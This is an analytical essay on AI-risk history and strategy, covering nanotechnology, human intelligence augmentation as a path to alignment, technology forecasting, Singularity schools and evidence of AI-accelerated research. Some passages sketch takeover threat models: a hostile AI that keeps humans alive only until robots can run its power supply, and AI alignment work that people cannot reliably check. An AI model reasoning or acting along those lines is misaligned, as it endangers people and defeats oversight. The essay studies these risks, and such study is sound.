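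The reply answers anyone who thinks that refuting nanotechnology refutes the danger from AI, but its defenders usually understate how much difference assemblers would make. An AI with assemblers could replace the whole human economy in days. Without them, it would need power stations, mines and chip factories, and for years people would be running most of these. If it killed a great many people with a disease, it could lose its electricity, so it would have a reason to keep us alive until robots could take over. We would also have longer to notice that something was wrong.

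Some proposals would also use nanotechnology as a defence, by having a limited AI design molecular machines that could stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI. These proposals depend on nanotechnology much more than the warnings about hostile AI do. A hostile AI could use any method that worked, while the defenders would need this particular method to work, and would need an AI that could design the machines without being dangerous itself. Sceptics doubt that such an AI is possible, since a system able to invent a whole new kind of engineering may not be limited enough to be safe.

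## Would more intelligent humans make advanced AI safer?

If an AI smart enough to protect the world might be too dangerous to build, people could try to become smarter themselves. In 1993 Vinge hoped that augmentation would be a safer way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, though he soon had doubts. Yudkowsky later decided that intelligence alone would not make an AI good. This gave augmentation a new purpose, since smarter people might work out how to give an AI good goals. Nobody has yet made an adult much more intelligent, so both sides argue mostly from analogy and from how very intelligent people already behave.

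### The case for improving people first

Nobody knows how to reliably give an AI good goals, but a person with an improved brain starts out with ordinary human ones. For this reason, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes humans as "pre-aligned". The smartest people have much the same emotions and social instincts as everyone else, and according to the supplement, modest enhancement should leave these unchanged. The term is slightly too strong, because the ordinary human range includes ambitious and cruel people, though we have long experience of that range and have laws and institutions to cope with it.

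Smarter people might also solve alignment sooner. Yudkowsky and Soares think today's researchers are bad at telling real solutions from false ones, like the alchemists who thought they understood how to turn lead into gold. Most sciences survive such mistakes because experiments eventually expose them, but a mistake with a superhuman AI could kill everyone first. Einstein worked out general relativity from rather little evidence, decades before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people a step or two smarter than Einstein would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only if it really would.

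Cleverer people might also see danger earlier. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on augmentation and writes as tsvibt (2025), argues in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that someone who understands exponential growth well can look at the first thousand cases of a pandemic and know when to worry. Similarly, an AI researcher who could picture just as vividly how an AI might improve itself would find it harder to ignore the risk. The researcher would also find it harder to dismiss critics of the work as ignorant if a great many of them were plainly cleverer. This may be so, but today's leading AI researchers are already far above average in intelligence, and they disagree sharply about the danger. Money and temperament probably explain some of that disagreement.

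Benson-Tilsen's shortest argument is a "reversal test", which means considering whether the opposite change would be an improvement. He thinks we would plainly not be safer from AI if people were less intelligent. It would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the safest, so he concludes that more intelligence should make us safer. His first claim is open to doubt, because a less intelligent humanity would probably take longer to build a dangerous AI, and one only as intelligent as chimpanzees would never build one.

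The most obvious objection to augmentation is that some of the more intelligent people it produces would work for AI companies. Benson-Tilsen calls this valid, and in January 2026 he published a sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, to collect the reasons why augmentation might increase the risk. He also replies that if society steers its cleverest people into dangerous work, that is a separate problem, which may take more brainpower to solve. That could well be true over a century, but it is less helpful if advanced AI arrives in fifteen years.

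Enhancement could also damage the motives that were supposed to make people trustworthy. In the 2024 survey *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen considers this danger greatest for uploading. The structures beneath the brain's cortex strongly influence what a person wants, and they are more varied than the cortex, so they would be much harder to model accurately. Engineers would be tempted to fill the gaps with whatever made the simulation run. An upload is also not limited by skull size, and someone else might learn how to build an AI from a half-successful upload.

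### Yudkowsky and the bird

In 2008 Yudkowsky doubted that augmentation was the better route. His chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, printed in Bostrom and Cirkovic's edited volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, covers augmentation in a single paragraph, but a longer version that circulated online gives it a whole section.

He took an extreme case, in which engineers scan a person's brain into a computer and slowly upgrade it until it is superintelligent, before anyone has built an AI. To simulate a brain faithfully, including its messy biology, the computer would have to be considerably more powerful than the brain. The scan would probably require strong nanotechnology, which could also produce a desktop computer with more processing power than all human brains combined. For some years before the first complete scan, researchers would have had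 very detailed pictures of neural circuits to learn from. Upgrading the upload would also require knowing how the brain's main functions contribute to intelligence, and anyone with this knowledge and hardware could more easily have built an AI.

Yudkowsky compared the plan to enlarging a living bird until it is as big and as fast as a Boeing 747. He argued that building a 747 from scratch is hard but easier than enlarging the bird, and that the finished aeroplane can then, "metaphorically speaking, upgrade the bird".

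He was right about the order, though developers needed neither nanotechnology nor a good theory of the brain to build capable AI.

He thought milder enhancement would probably be too weak. Raising an average person's IQ to 140 does not give humanity an ability it lacked, and caffeine will not make anybody substantially smarter than Einstein. The same money might be better spent on finding an extremely clever living person to work on the problem. He feared, as he had in 1999, that stronger enhancement might drive people mad. When considering how much damage an evil augmented person could do, he first asked whether they were creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

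He thought human augmentation and AI each had a safety advantage. A kind person already has the moral complexity that programmers would struggle to put into a machine. An AI could be designed from the start to stay stable as it improved itself, with wide margins for error that the brain never evolved. AI has mostly lost that advantage, because developers now train their systems instead of designing them piece by piece.

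The printed chapter concludes that augmentation is "not necessarily safer, or easier, than Friendly AI", although successful augmentation would make Friendly AI easier to build. Yudkowsky had considered both at the start of his career and chosen AI, mainly because he did not expect powerful enhancement to arrive in time. He worried about regulators and about the years even a genius needs to learn a subject. But his view was tentative, and he said he might change jobs if somebody found a method that was easier and safer than AI and powerful enough to matter.

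He would not agree to stop work on Friendly AI while others tried to enhance people. He reasoned that if AI proved much harder than enhancement, the work would have done no harm, but if it proved easier, waiting could be fatal.

### How clever is clever enough?

The computer engineer Wei Dai disagreed about the harm. In *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), he argued that people seem barely clever enough to build any superintelligent AI. A safe one is harder to build, so it would be surprising if exactly the same level of intelligence were enough for both. He concluded that an attempt to build a safe AI at that time would probably fail, and that it might leak ideas to less careful groups, provoke competitors, take resources from augmentation or produce a dangerous AI by accident.

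He thought the risk of such an accident would rise and then fall as the builders' intelligence increased. People of low ability could not build an AI, people of very high ability would build it properly, and the danger would be greatest in between. He wanted to produce many more people of von Neumann's ability, by cloning or embryo selection, and to delay all significant work on AI until they had grown up. If that went wrong, he expected human values to have at least some influence on whatever future was left.

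His curve weakens the reversal test. If people today are still on the rising side of the U, a small increase in intelligence would make an accident more likely, and only a large one would take them past the peak, where the risk falls. Benson-Tilsen also prefers large effects, but for a more practical reason. He writes in *FAQ why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* that the hard part is finding any method we have good reason to think raises general intelligence, and that anyone who has found one can probably make its effect strong.

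One reader replied to Wei Dai that people build things with accumulated knowledge as well as intelligence, since the same species invented windmills and later the space shuttle without much change in its brains. Wei Dai answered that he was thinking of the next hundred years, because uploading or augmentation would probably arrive by then anyway. Another reader thought that getting enhanced people to work on reducing AI risk was "itself an alignment problem", because they might do nothing or decide to speed AI up.

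Roko had earlier proposed enhancing human intelligence as a way to reduce existential risk in general. Two objections to that idea still apply. Risk need not move in one direction as intelligence rises, as in Wei Dai's curve. And any real policy would make particular groups smarter, so its effect on risk would depend on who they were.

Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI, reviewed the arguments in 2013 and was fairly sceptical. One argument was that building a safe AI might require a large team with IQs above 200, whereas people with IQs between 130 and 170 could build a dangerous one given a few more decades, a lot of computing power and plenty of trial and error. Muehlhauser guessed that the second group could also build a safe one in 50 to 150 years, if they worked on the right problems and did not have to race anybody. If they failed, he expected the cause to be poor philosophical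 judgement. He was not convinced that this improves much with IQ beyond about 140, because he knew too many people with very high IQs who held what he considered terrible ideas about what an AI should do.

A commenter suggested that it would be better to ask how likely a team is to be right when it believes it has built a safe AI, and whether a team with IQs of 200 would be right more often than a team with IQs of 150. Yudkowsky and Soares make nearly the same argument using alchemists. This is the most promising version of the case for augmentation, but it assumes that more intelligent people are better judges of their own ideas, which Muehlhauser doubted.

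He also considered keeping an enhancement secret so that only safety researchers could use it. He thought this would be very hard unless the method had a terrible side effect, such as a 10 per cent chance of cancer, that only the most devoted would accept. His main worry was economic growth. A powerful enhancement would probably spread widely and speed up all of science, and he leaned reluctantly towards the view that slower growth gave the world a better chance of getting AI right.

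### Which work would speed up more?

Muehlhauser's worry is easier to judge with a simple model. Suppose that at the present pace the work needed to make AI safe will take *S* years, and the work needed to build a dangerous AI will take *C* years. Enhanced researchers do the safety work *s* times as fast and the capability work *c* times as fast. Safety then finishes first if

*S* / *s* < *C* / *c*, which is the same as *s* / *c* > *S* / *C*

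Nobody knows *S* or *C*, but whatever their values, enhancement improves the odds only if *s* is larger than *c*, unless something other than enhancement holds back the capability work.

If safety work would take 60 years, near the optimistic end of Muehlhauser's range, and dangerous AI would take 15, then enhancement that makes both kinds of work three times as fast reduces these to 20 years and 5. Dangerous AI still arrives first. If safety work goes three times as fast and capability work only twice as fast, they take 20 years and 7.5. Safety work then takes 2.7 times as long as capability work instead of four times, but it still finishes too late. On these figures, safety work would finish first only if its speedup, *s*, were more than four times the speedup of capability work, *c*.

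*s* could exceed *c* either because enhanced people choose safety work more often than researchers do now or because safety work depends more on intelligence. Benson-Tilsen argues for the second. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. It is easier to make a pile of nuclear fuel that melts down than one that produces useful power. People trying to build a powerful AI of any kind can also learn from repeated failures, but those who want a safe one may get only one attempt. They therefore have to understand the problem in advance, which is where extra intelligence should help most.

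This is a good argument, and the way companies now build AI gives it some support, since much of the progress comes from larger computers, which cleverer researchers alone cannot provide. Muehlhauser had accepted a related point from Carl Shulman, that enhancement would make designers' understanding matter more relative to hardware in AI development, but he doubted that the effect was large enough to change the outcome. Clever people also invent better chips and training methods, so *c* could still be high.

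It is also not always possible to speed up one kind of work alone. In the discussion under *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies*, participants sorted research topics by whether they would also help somebody build a dangerous AI. They thought work on the nature of ethics was unlikely to help, but work on how a machine should reason about uncertain mathematics probably would, and they doubted that researchers could keep such results secret for long.

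### Halting AI and enhancing people

By 2023 Yudkowsky had moved far from his 2008 position. He told an interviewer that nobody would solve alignment in a few years, even if AI development stopped, and that he hoped human enhancement would work instead. He summed up his advice to humanity as "back off and augment", but he was not confident there would be time for genetically engineered people.

This avoids the difficulty about *s* and *c* by using a halt to hold *c* down. Yudkowsky and Soares insist that augmentation would not work alongside an AI race. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that even if medical advances produced people much smarter than Einstein, they probably could not solve alignment in six years while everyone else rushed to build advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that many such people might solve it given years or decades. They consider the plan's success very uncertain,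 recommend it as one option among several, and invite readers who dislike it to support the halt anyway.

They reject having AI do the alignment research, which many AI researchers would prefer. If the best human researchers cannot solve the problem, an AI that could solve it would be clever enough to be dangerous, and people could not reliably check its answer. Other people could not fully check the work of enhanced researchers either, but they would have more reason to believe that those researchers meant well.

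In his overview, Benson-Tilsen aims for many people with intelligence seven standard deviations above average. That would be an IQ of about 205, if a test could measure it, and chance alone would produce about one such person in a trillion births. He rules out most of the easy methods, including drugs and brain training, as too weak. Implants would probably need more than a million connections to make a major difference, and in 2024 they had fewer than ten thousand. He guesses that editing the genes of adult brain cells could add two or three standard deviations at most.

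His preferred method is to make a baby from a cell chosen or edited to carry a great many favourable genetic variants. He estimates that this could add about 50 IQ points, making it far more ambitious than choosing among a couple's embryos, which adds a few. A gain of 50 would bring the child of average parents to 150, so reaching 205 would take exceptional parents, better predictors or much stronger selection. Nobody yet knows how to put such a cell into the right state to develop into a healthy child.

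Pushing one trait that far may cause harm. In *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, a supporter of genetic enhancement pointed out that farmers have bred chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Somebody replied that those chickens have many health problems, and feared that an extreme mind might suffer in a similar way. The supporter blamed breeders who cared about little besides growth, and thought that parents could select for mental health at the same time. That seems reasonable for people near the normal range, where there is evidence, but there is no evidence about people with an IQ of 205.

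### Who gets enhanced?

Vinge worried in 1993 that augmentation would create a sinister elite, and the new proposal raised the same worry. If companies sell enhancement, rich families in rich countries will probably buy it first. Benson-Tilsen thinks augmentation would help the majority restrain the few who want to build dangerous AI, but only if it is widely available. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a small group of enhanced researchers might try to seize power, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, raise their intelligence slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

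Fairness and safety conflict here. Sharing an enhancement widely is fairer, but the people who want to build AI also get it, so *c* rises along with *s*. Restricting it to safety researchers would hold *c* down but create the kind of elite that Vinge feared.

Nobody can do this sorting in advance with children. A reader of Muehlhauser's suggested that people worried about AI should enhance their own children and raise them to care about the problem. But the children might prefer another career, such as music. Unlike adult volunteers, they also cannot consent to the procedure.

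### Could a halt last long enough?

A reply to *New cause area human intelligence amplification*, a proposal from March 2026, calls time the biggest obstacle. An enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years, and AI that matches people at most intellectual work might arrive within 15. Benson-Tilsen responds to a similar objection in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He thinks there is quite a substantial chance of having enough time, and that implants or drugs that reawaken a childlike ability to learn could in theory be much quicker. The proposal argues that if AI is 40 or 50 years away, getting enhanced people ten years sooner would still reduce the risk appreciably.

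By the earlier figures, safety work needs 60 years at the present pace and dangerous AI needs 15. Suppose the first enhanced researchers start in 25 years and do safety work twice as fast. Without a halt, dangerous AI arrives ten years before they start, so their intelligence makes no difference. With a complete halt, ordinary researchers do the first 25 years of safety work and the enhanced ones finish the remaining 35 in 17.5, so AI is safe to build after 42.5 years. The halt can end somewhat earlier, because dangerous AI still takes time to build once work on it resumes.

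| Speed of capability work after the halt | Shortest halt that is long enough |
|---|---|
| No enhancement | 45 years |
| Enhancement, capability work no faster | 27.5 years |
| Enhancement, capability work 1.5 times as fast | 32.5 years |
| Enhancement, capability work twice as fast | 35 years |
| Enhancement, capability work three times as fast | 37.5 years |

Enhancement shortens the necessary halt in every row, even where it speeds up capability work more than safety work, because the halt delays capability work until most of the safety work is done. The halt still has to last decades. The calculation assumes that nobody cheats and that safety researchers can make progress without new AI systems to study.

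One participant in *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence* could barely see a route to any ban, and saw no route to one strict enough to stop reckless groups for ten or twenty years. The supporter of genetic enhancement agreed that gene editing would probably not help without some kind of pause. A ban also becomes harder to enforce if computers keep improving. In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. At that rate it would fall by 17 points while the first enhanced children were growing up, so a halt that long would probably have to restrict computer chips as well as AI research.

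Another participant thought a long pause would itself be dangerous, because present technology may already let a dictatorship last indefinitely. If countries can become permanent dictatorships but never stop being them, more of the world will end up that way the longer we wait. The supporter replied that the world had on the whole become more democratic over time, and considered nuclear war and engineered pandemics serious but much smaller risks than AI. Those risks still accumulate during a pause. Even a 0.5 per cent annual chance of some other catastrophe would add up to about 16 per cent over 35 years, so a pause that long is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger from AI by more than that.

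Some people in the same discussion doubted that enhancement was needed. One pointed out that alignment was a young field that had worked with little money, and expected it to progress like other technical subjects if it got more time and funding. Another thought that if overconfidence is the main problem, an organisation built around getting the answer right the first time could correct much of it without making anyone more intelligent. Both approaches would also benefit from a halt, but they wouldn't require waiting for enhanced children to grow up.

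## How predictable did these plans assume technology to be?

Any estimate of how long a halt to AI would have to last depends on guesses about when dangerous AI will arrive and when the safety work will be finished. The earlier transhumanist plans had the same weakness. They relied on four assumptions about prediction, often without distinguishing them: that people can know what a technology could do before anyone builds it, that they can predict its arrival date from past trends, that they can tell which of several technologies will come first and change the order, and that they can foresee very little once minds greater than ours exist.

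### Knowing what is possible

Drexler devoted a chapter of *Engines of Creation* to prediction. He conceded that forecasts of dates and costs usually fail. The space shuttle was clearly possible, yet forecasters got its first launch date wrong by several years and its cost wrong by billions of dollars. He also thought that nobody can foretell scientific discoveries, because saying exactly what you will learn next year would require knowing it already. But natural law limits what any machine can do, and he thought engineers could often work out where those limits lie. He compared technological development to a race towards them in which "the finish line is predictable", even if the runners' route and speed are not.

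Engineers can do this because they usually need only an inequality. The designer of a suspension bridge does not have to know the exact stress in a cable or the exact stress that would snap it, only that the first is smaller than the second. With a wide enough margin, the bridge stands even if physicists later revise the theory behind the calculation. Spacecraft engineers still plan flights with Newton's theory of gravity, although Einstein's replaced it. When Voyager's cameras existed only as drawings, scientists were able to predict how sharp its pictures of Saturn's rings would be, but not what they would show.

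Drexler later named this kind of work exploratory engineering. It means using only well-tested physics to design something that nobody can yet build, in order to set a lower limit on what a future technology could do. Because the design doesn't have to be cheap, efficient or possible to make with current tools, the engineer can choose a wasteful one that is easier to analyse, and leave large margins wherever the figures are uncertain. Merkle's scheme for repairing a brain one molecule at a time is an example. If its analysis is sound, future engineers could repair a brain at least that well, but the scheme doesn't show when they could do this, and they may prefer a quite different method.

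Drexler's historical example was Leonardo da Vinci, who drew ball bearings about three centuries before people used them and an improved gear tooth almost two centuries before anyone made it. Leonardo understood geometry and levers, so he could be fairly sure that these devices would work once somebody could make hard, accurate parts. He knew from birds that flight was possible, but nobody yet had the science of aerodynamics needed to design a wing, so his flying machines could never have flown as he drew them.

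Drexler thought an assembler would be predictable like the gears, not uncertain like the wings, because we know the laws of ordinary matter well and atoms come ready-made and identical, unlike Renaissance machine parts. But people can know the laws without being able to calculate much from them. Physicists had the equations of fluid flow by the 1840s, and the Wright brothers still had to test their wings in a wind tunnel in 1901. Some of Drexler's design does have a wide margin for error, as gears do. Heat should shake his robotic arm by about a twelfth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms, and if the arm were only a quarter as stiff as he calculated, it would still shake by only about a sixth. Nobody has shown a similar margin for the whole range of reactions at the arm's tip, where the wrong reaction may be nearly as easy as the right one. Smalley's best objection concerned these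 reactions.

Drexler's distinction between science and engineering has held up in one fair test. When he wrote, biochemists could not predict how natural proteins fold, and some had little hope of designing new ones soon. He replied that design should be easier, because natural proteins did not evolve to fold in ways people can predict, while a designer can choose ones that do. In 2003 David Baker's group designed a protein with a shape unknown in nature, 17 years before AlphaFold could reliably predict the shapes of natural ones.

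His argument was weaker when he moved from what is possible to what will happen. He argued that competition would push technology to the limits of physics, because nobody could really stop an advance that improved life or increased military power. But Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976, and airlines retired it in 2003. Assemblers were expected to improve both medicine and weapons, but forty years later no government is known to have seriously tried to build one.

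He also expected engineers to design products on computers before the first assembler existed, so that years of design work would suddenly become hardware once it was built. He called this "design-ahead". This is a prediction about the pace of technology, which he said was the hardest thing to predict.

### Reading dates off a curve

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, thinks people can predict dates as well as limits. He argues that change speeds up because technology helps people make more technology, so the next thirty years will bring more change than the last thirty, though most people expect about the same amount. He plots transistor density, the cost of DNA sequencing, the resolution of brain scans and much else on a scale that turns steady doubling into a straight line, then extends the line. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he concluded that by about 2045 people would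 be able to upload their minds and escape death. He has also predicted many times that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, by conversing in writing well enough for a judge to take it for a person.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied in 2008 with *The Singularity Is Far*. He granted that Kurzweil knows every exponential eventually flattens, but disagreed about how soon. Kurzweil expected most trends to continue until they met physical limits. Aaronson saw a few fragile victories, and pointed out that progress in transport and energy had slowed. He reluctantly guessed that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away, though he allowed for surprises. That estimate looks badly wrong in December 2026.

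Yudkowsky commented under the post and disagreed with both of them. He thought Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was useless for predicting when AI would arrive, because AI depended on research breakthroughs. He also thought Aaronson was mistaking ignorance for knowledge. A problem feels very hard when you don't know how to solve it, but that feeling is poor evidence that the solution is far off. Yudkowsky wrote that heavier-than-air flight looked fifty years away or impossible both when it was a hundred years away and when it was five years away.

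Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, described the same difficulty as a difference between grind and insight. Grind is hard work by many people, which averages out to a fairly steady pace, as with Moore's law. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. Forecasters can use computing trends to date AI only after showing that AI needs no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many skipped this step. Their example of a problem whose solution nobody could sensibly date was the Riemann hypothesis, which a mathematician at Anthropic proved with the company's AI in November 2026.

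Progress in AI depended more on routine work than the sceptics expected, since companies made much of it by training larger networks on more data with more chips. It also needed some new ideas, including the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017, and nothing in Kurzweil's curves had pointed to it.

Even if computing power grows at a steady rate, predicting when computers will match the human brain requires knowing how powerful the brain is. Vinge reported that participants at a workshop in August 1992 disagreed about this. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while others suspected that single neurons do far more than people generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every 18 months, they would close the smaller gap in 15 years,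 by 2007, and the larger one in 50 years, by 2042.

The rate of progress can change too. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour, and METR estimated that it was doubling every seven months. Extending that trend would have given about seven hours by November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models had by then reached up to 27 hours, on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from earlier that year, had already described growth speeding up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold.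 It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there was no sign of one by November 2026.

A month of full-time work is about 170 hours, less than three doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that length around September 2027 at the present pace and in mid-2028 at the old one. Those dates are close enough for most purposes, so extrapolation can be quite useful over a year or two. Nobody can do even this much for assemblers, because there has never been a series of steadily better ones to plot.

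### Knowing the order, and changing it

People who wanted AI before nanotechnology needed to know which was ahead, but not exact dates. In 1986, Drexler asked whether we would develop "monster technologies" before "cage technologies", and he thought our survival depended on speeding up some developments and slowing down others. This is consistent with his doubts about dates, because people can speed up a project without knowing when it will finish.

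Yudkowsky likewise wrote *The Plan to Singularity* to influence which technologies arrived first, not to forecast it. The Plan includes a rule he named Clemmensen's Law, which holds that modest changes to the existing system would hardly affect when the Singularity came, and that radical ones would probably delay it by causing upheaval. He took this as a reason to stay out of politics and work on the technology directly.

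However, the forecast dates can show which technology would come first only if their errors are small compared with the gap between them. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology at about 2010 and AI at 2020, a gap of ten years. His 95 per cent range for nanotechnology was 18 years wide, which implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 years if the errors follow a bell curve. If AI's date was equally uncertain and the two errors were independent, AI had only a 6 per cent chance of arriving first without help. But nanotechnology is already 16 years late, and a standard deviation of 15 years for each date looks more realistic now. That is larger than the gap that made the race seem so urgent, and it raises AI's chance of arriving first to 32 per cent.

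AI did arrive first, but the Plan had little to do with it. Companies built AI using a different method from Yudkowsky's. No volunteers built an open-source AI industry around his design, and his institute produced no seed AI. The movement may still have had some influence, since DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference. If that meeting made AI arrive sooner, it did so through a company whose methods the Plan had not anticipated.

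The order in which technologies will arrive is easier to predict when one depends on another. Copying a particular brain, for example, requires scanning it first. Neither AI nor assemblers depended on the other in this way, so the argument relied heavily on predicted dates.

### Three kinds of Singularity

Vinge based his claim about prediction on his experience as a novelist. He said science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to be able to set their strangest inventions millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations soon reached something unknowable. People often credit him with comparing this limit to an event horizon, the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns. A reader of *FAI FAQ draft*, an explanation of the Singularity posted for comment, pointed out that Vinge never mentions one in his 1993 article.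 Another reader added that physics still works at an event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity.

By 2007 people were using the word "Singularity" for several different ideas. Yudkowsky separated them in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, and gave each school a core claim and a strong claim.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
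|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than we expect | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date inventions fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything that happens after such minds exist |
| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can design still smarter minds | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement, so intelligence shoots up until it meets physical limits |

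The core claims support one another, but the strong claims mostly conflict. Kurzweil, for example, predicted that a computer would think as well as a person in 2029 and that the singularity would come in 2045. On the strong explosion view, that computer should reach superintelligence long before 2045, and on the strong event-horizon view, nobody can say anything about 2045. In his comment to Aaronson, Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil gave self-improving AI no role except to keep the existing curve going.

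Current evidence tests the intelligence explosion more directly than the other two strong claims. Yudkowsky compared the explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 further improvements, the process dies out after a total of ten (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). If the average is above one, the process keeps growing until a needed resource runs short.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up work at one leading company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning because Anthropic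 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A doubling shows that the feedback exists, but not that the average is above one. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three steps. Better models do more research work, that work adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces better models. The report persuaded Davidson that the first step is much stronger than he had thought, and that AI will soon do all AI research. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow the second step. He became only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion, which he called "far from inevitable".

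Vinge's strong claim goes too far. A weaker chess player can't predict Deep Blue's next move, but can predict that each of its bishops will stay on squares of one colour and that Deep Blue will win. A superhuman mind would also have to obey natural law, so any limits Drexler got right would still apply once it existed. Anyone who knew its goals could predict something about the results without knowing how it would achieve them.

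Aaronson objected to the claim for a different reason. Beyond a fairly low threshold, every computer can simulate every other, given enough time and memory, so he saw no reason to think that future minds must be as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. He suggested that we could perhaps understand their history by "playing it in extreme slow motion". He may be right, but someone who has to decide something this year can't, in practice, predict a plan that would take ten thousand years to follow.

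### How can anyone plan to survive the unforeseeable?

Most of these people hoped to be alive after the Singularity, which is odd to plan for if nobody can know what it will be like. This uncertainty matters most for cryonics patients, because somebody in that unknown world has to want to revive them. Drexler was more confident about this step than any other, although on Vinge's account it is the one we know least about.

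Staying alive keeps your options open, but this is a decisive reason to seek survival only if nothing in the future could be worse than death. Vinge wrote that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility. He imagined minds much like ours kept as components of larger systems, a few of them doing nothing but processing signals. If you know nothing about what is coming, you have no more reason to want to live to see it than to want to miss it.

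Vinge's own talk contains a better reply. He thought nobody could prevent the Singularity, but he compared it to an avalanche, which something small can trigger, and wrote that we have "the freedom to establish initial conditions". A plan for survival can do without a picture of the future if some action available now makes a good outcome more likely. Someone has good reason to move to a country with honest courts even if they can't foresee which disputes they will end up in. Similarly, an AI that cares whether people live is more likely to keep them alive than one that does not, whatever methods it uses.

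This reply works only if Vinge's strong claim, that we can foresee nothing beyond superhuman intelligence, is false. If it were true, we would have no more reason to expect a good outcome from an AI built to care about people than from one built to make paperclips. Vinge also made a weaker and much more believable claim, that it might not be clear which nudge was the right one. Anybody who plans to survive the Singularity assumes that some of what we do beforehand will have roughly the effects we expect. Vinge assumed this too when he wrote that immortality would be achievable if the Singularity went well.

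### Scoring the dates

Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. Such predictions had a long history. In 1950 Alan Turing expected computers to fool about 30 per cent of judges by 2000. In 1965 Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not before the century ended. In March 1981 CBS radio quoted a NASA scientist who expected engineers to be able to build self-replicating robots within twenty years.

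| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing: computers fool 30% of judges | 2000 | Missed by about two decades |
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | by 2000 | Missed |
| NASA scientist: self-replicating robots | 2001 | Missed |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 | Open, and looking good |
| Drexler: nanotechnology | 2015 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: nanotechnology | about 2010 | Missed |
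| Yudkowsky: adults altered for rationality | 2015 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: headbands linking mind and computer | 2020 | Missed |
| Yudkowsky: AI | 2020 | Late, by an amount that depends on the definition |
| Yudkowsky: people modified as children | 2030 | Almost certain to miss |
| Yudkowsky: uploading | 2040 | Open |
| Kurzweil: Turing test | 2029 | Met already in short conversations |
| Kurzweil: uploading and an end to death | about 2045 | Open |

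None of the technologies on Yudkowsky's list had arrived by 2020 to change the dates for the others, so it is fair to score his CRNS dates up to then. Nanotechnology had not arrived even by the end of his 95 per cent range, a miss that should happen in only about one forecast in forty. It is probably true that his dates assumed the pace of 2000 would continue, and that work on assemblers then lost momentum. That could be said in his defence, but a date that holds only if nothing slows down is not much use to someone planning their old age. The date for people modified as children has already failed, because a child born in 2026 will be only four in 2030.

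Vinge deserves credit for basing his forecast mainly on the growth of computing power, which did turn out to matter a great deal, and for describing what we would see if he was wrong. In that case, computer performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design of better computers. Processor clock speeds did stop rising in about 2005, but chip makers kept increasing total computing power by running many processors side by side.

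His success so far does not show that extrapolation is reliable in general. A 26-year window like his, picked at random from the century after 1993, would have had about one chance in four of covering any given year. Good was just as confident in 1965, and we remember him for his argument rather than the date he predicted. Kurzweil's curves are meant to cover nanotechnology and brain scanning as well as AI, but AI has advanced much further than the others. A reliable method should have worked for assemblers too.

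Recent forecasts about AI have mostly erred in the other direction. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd (2026) found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had expected much too little progress. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was, and the leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. Todd had been more hopeful than most, but he predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September.

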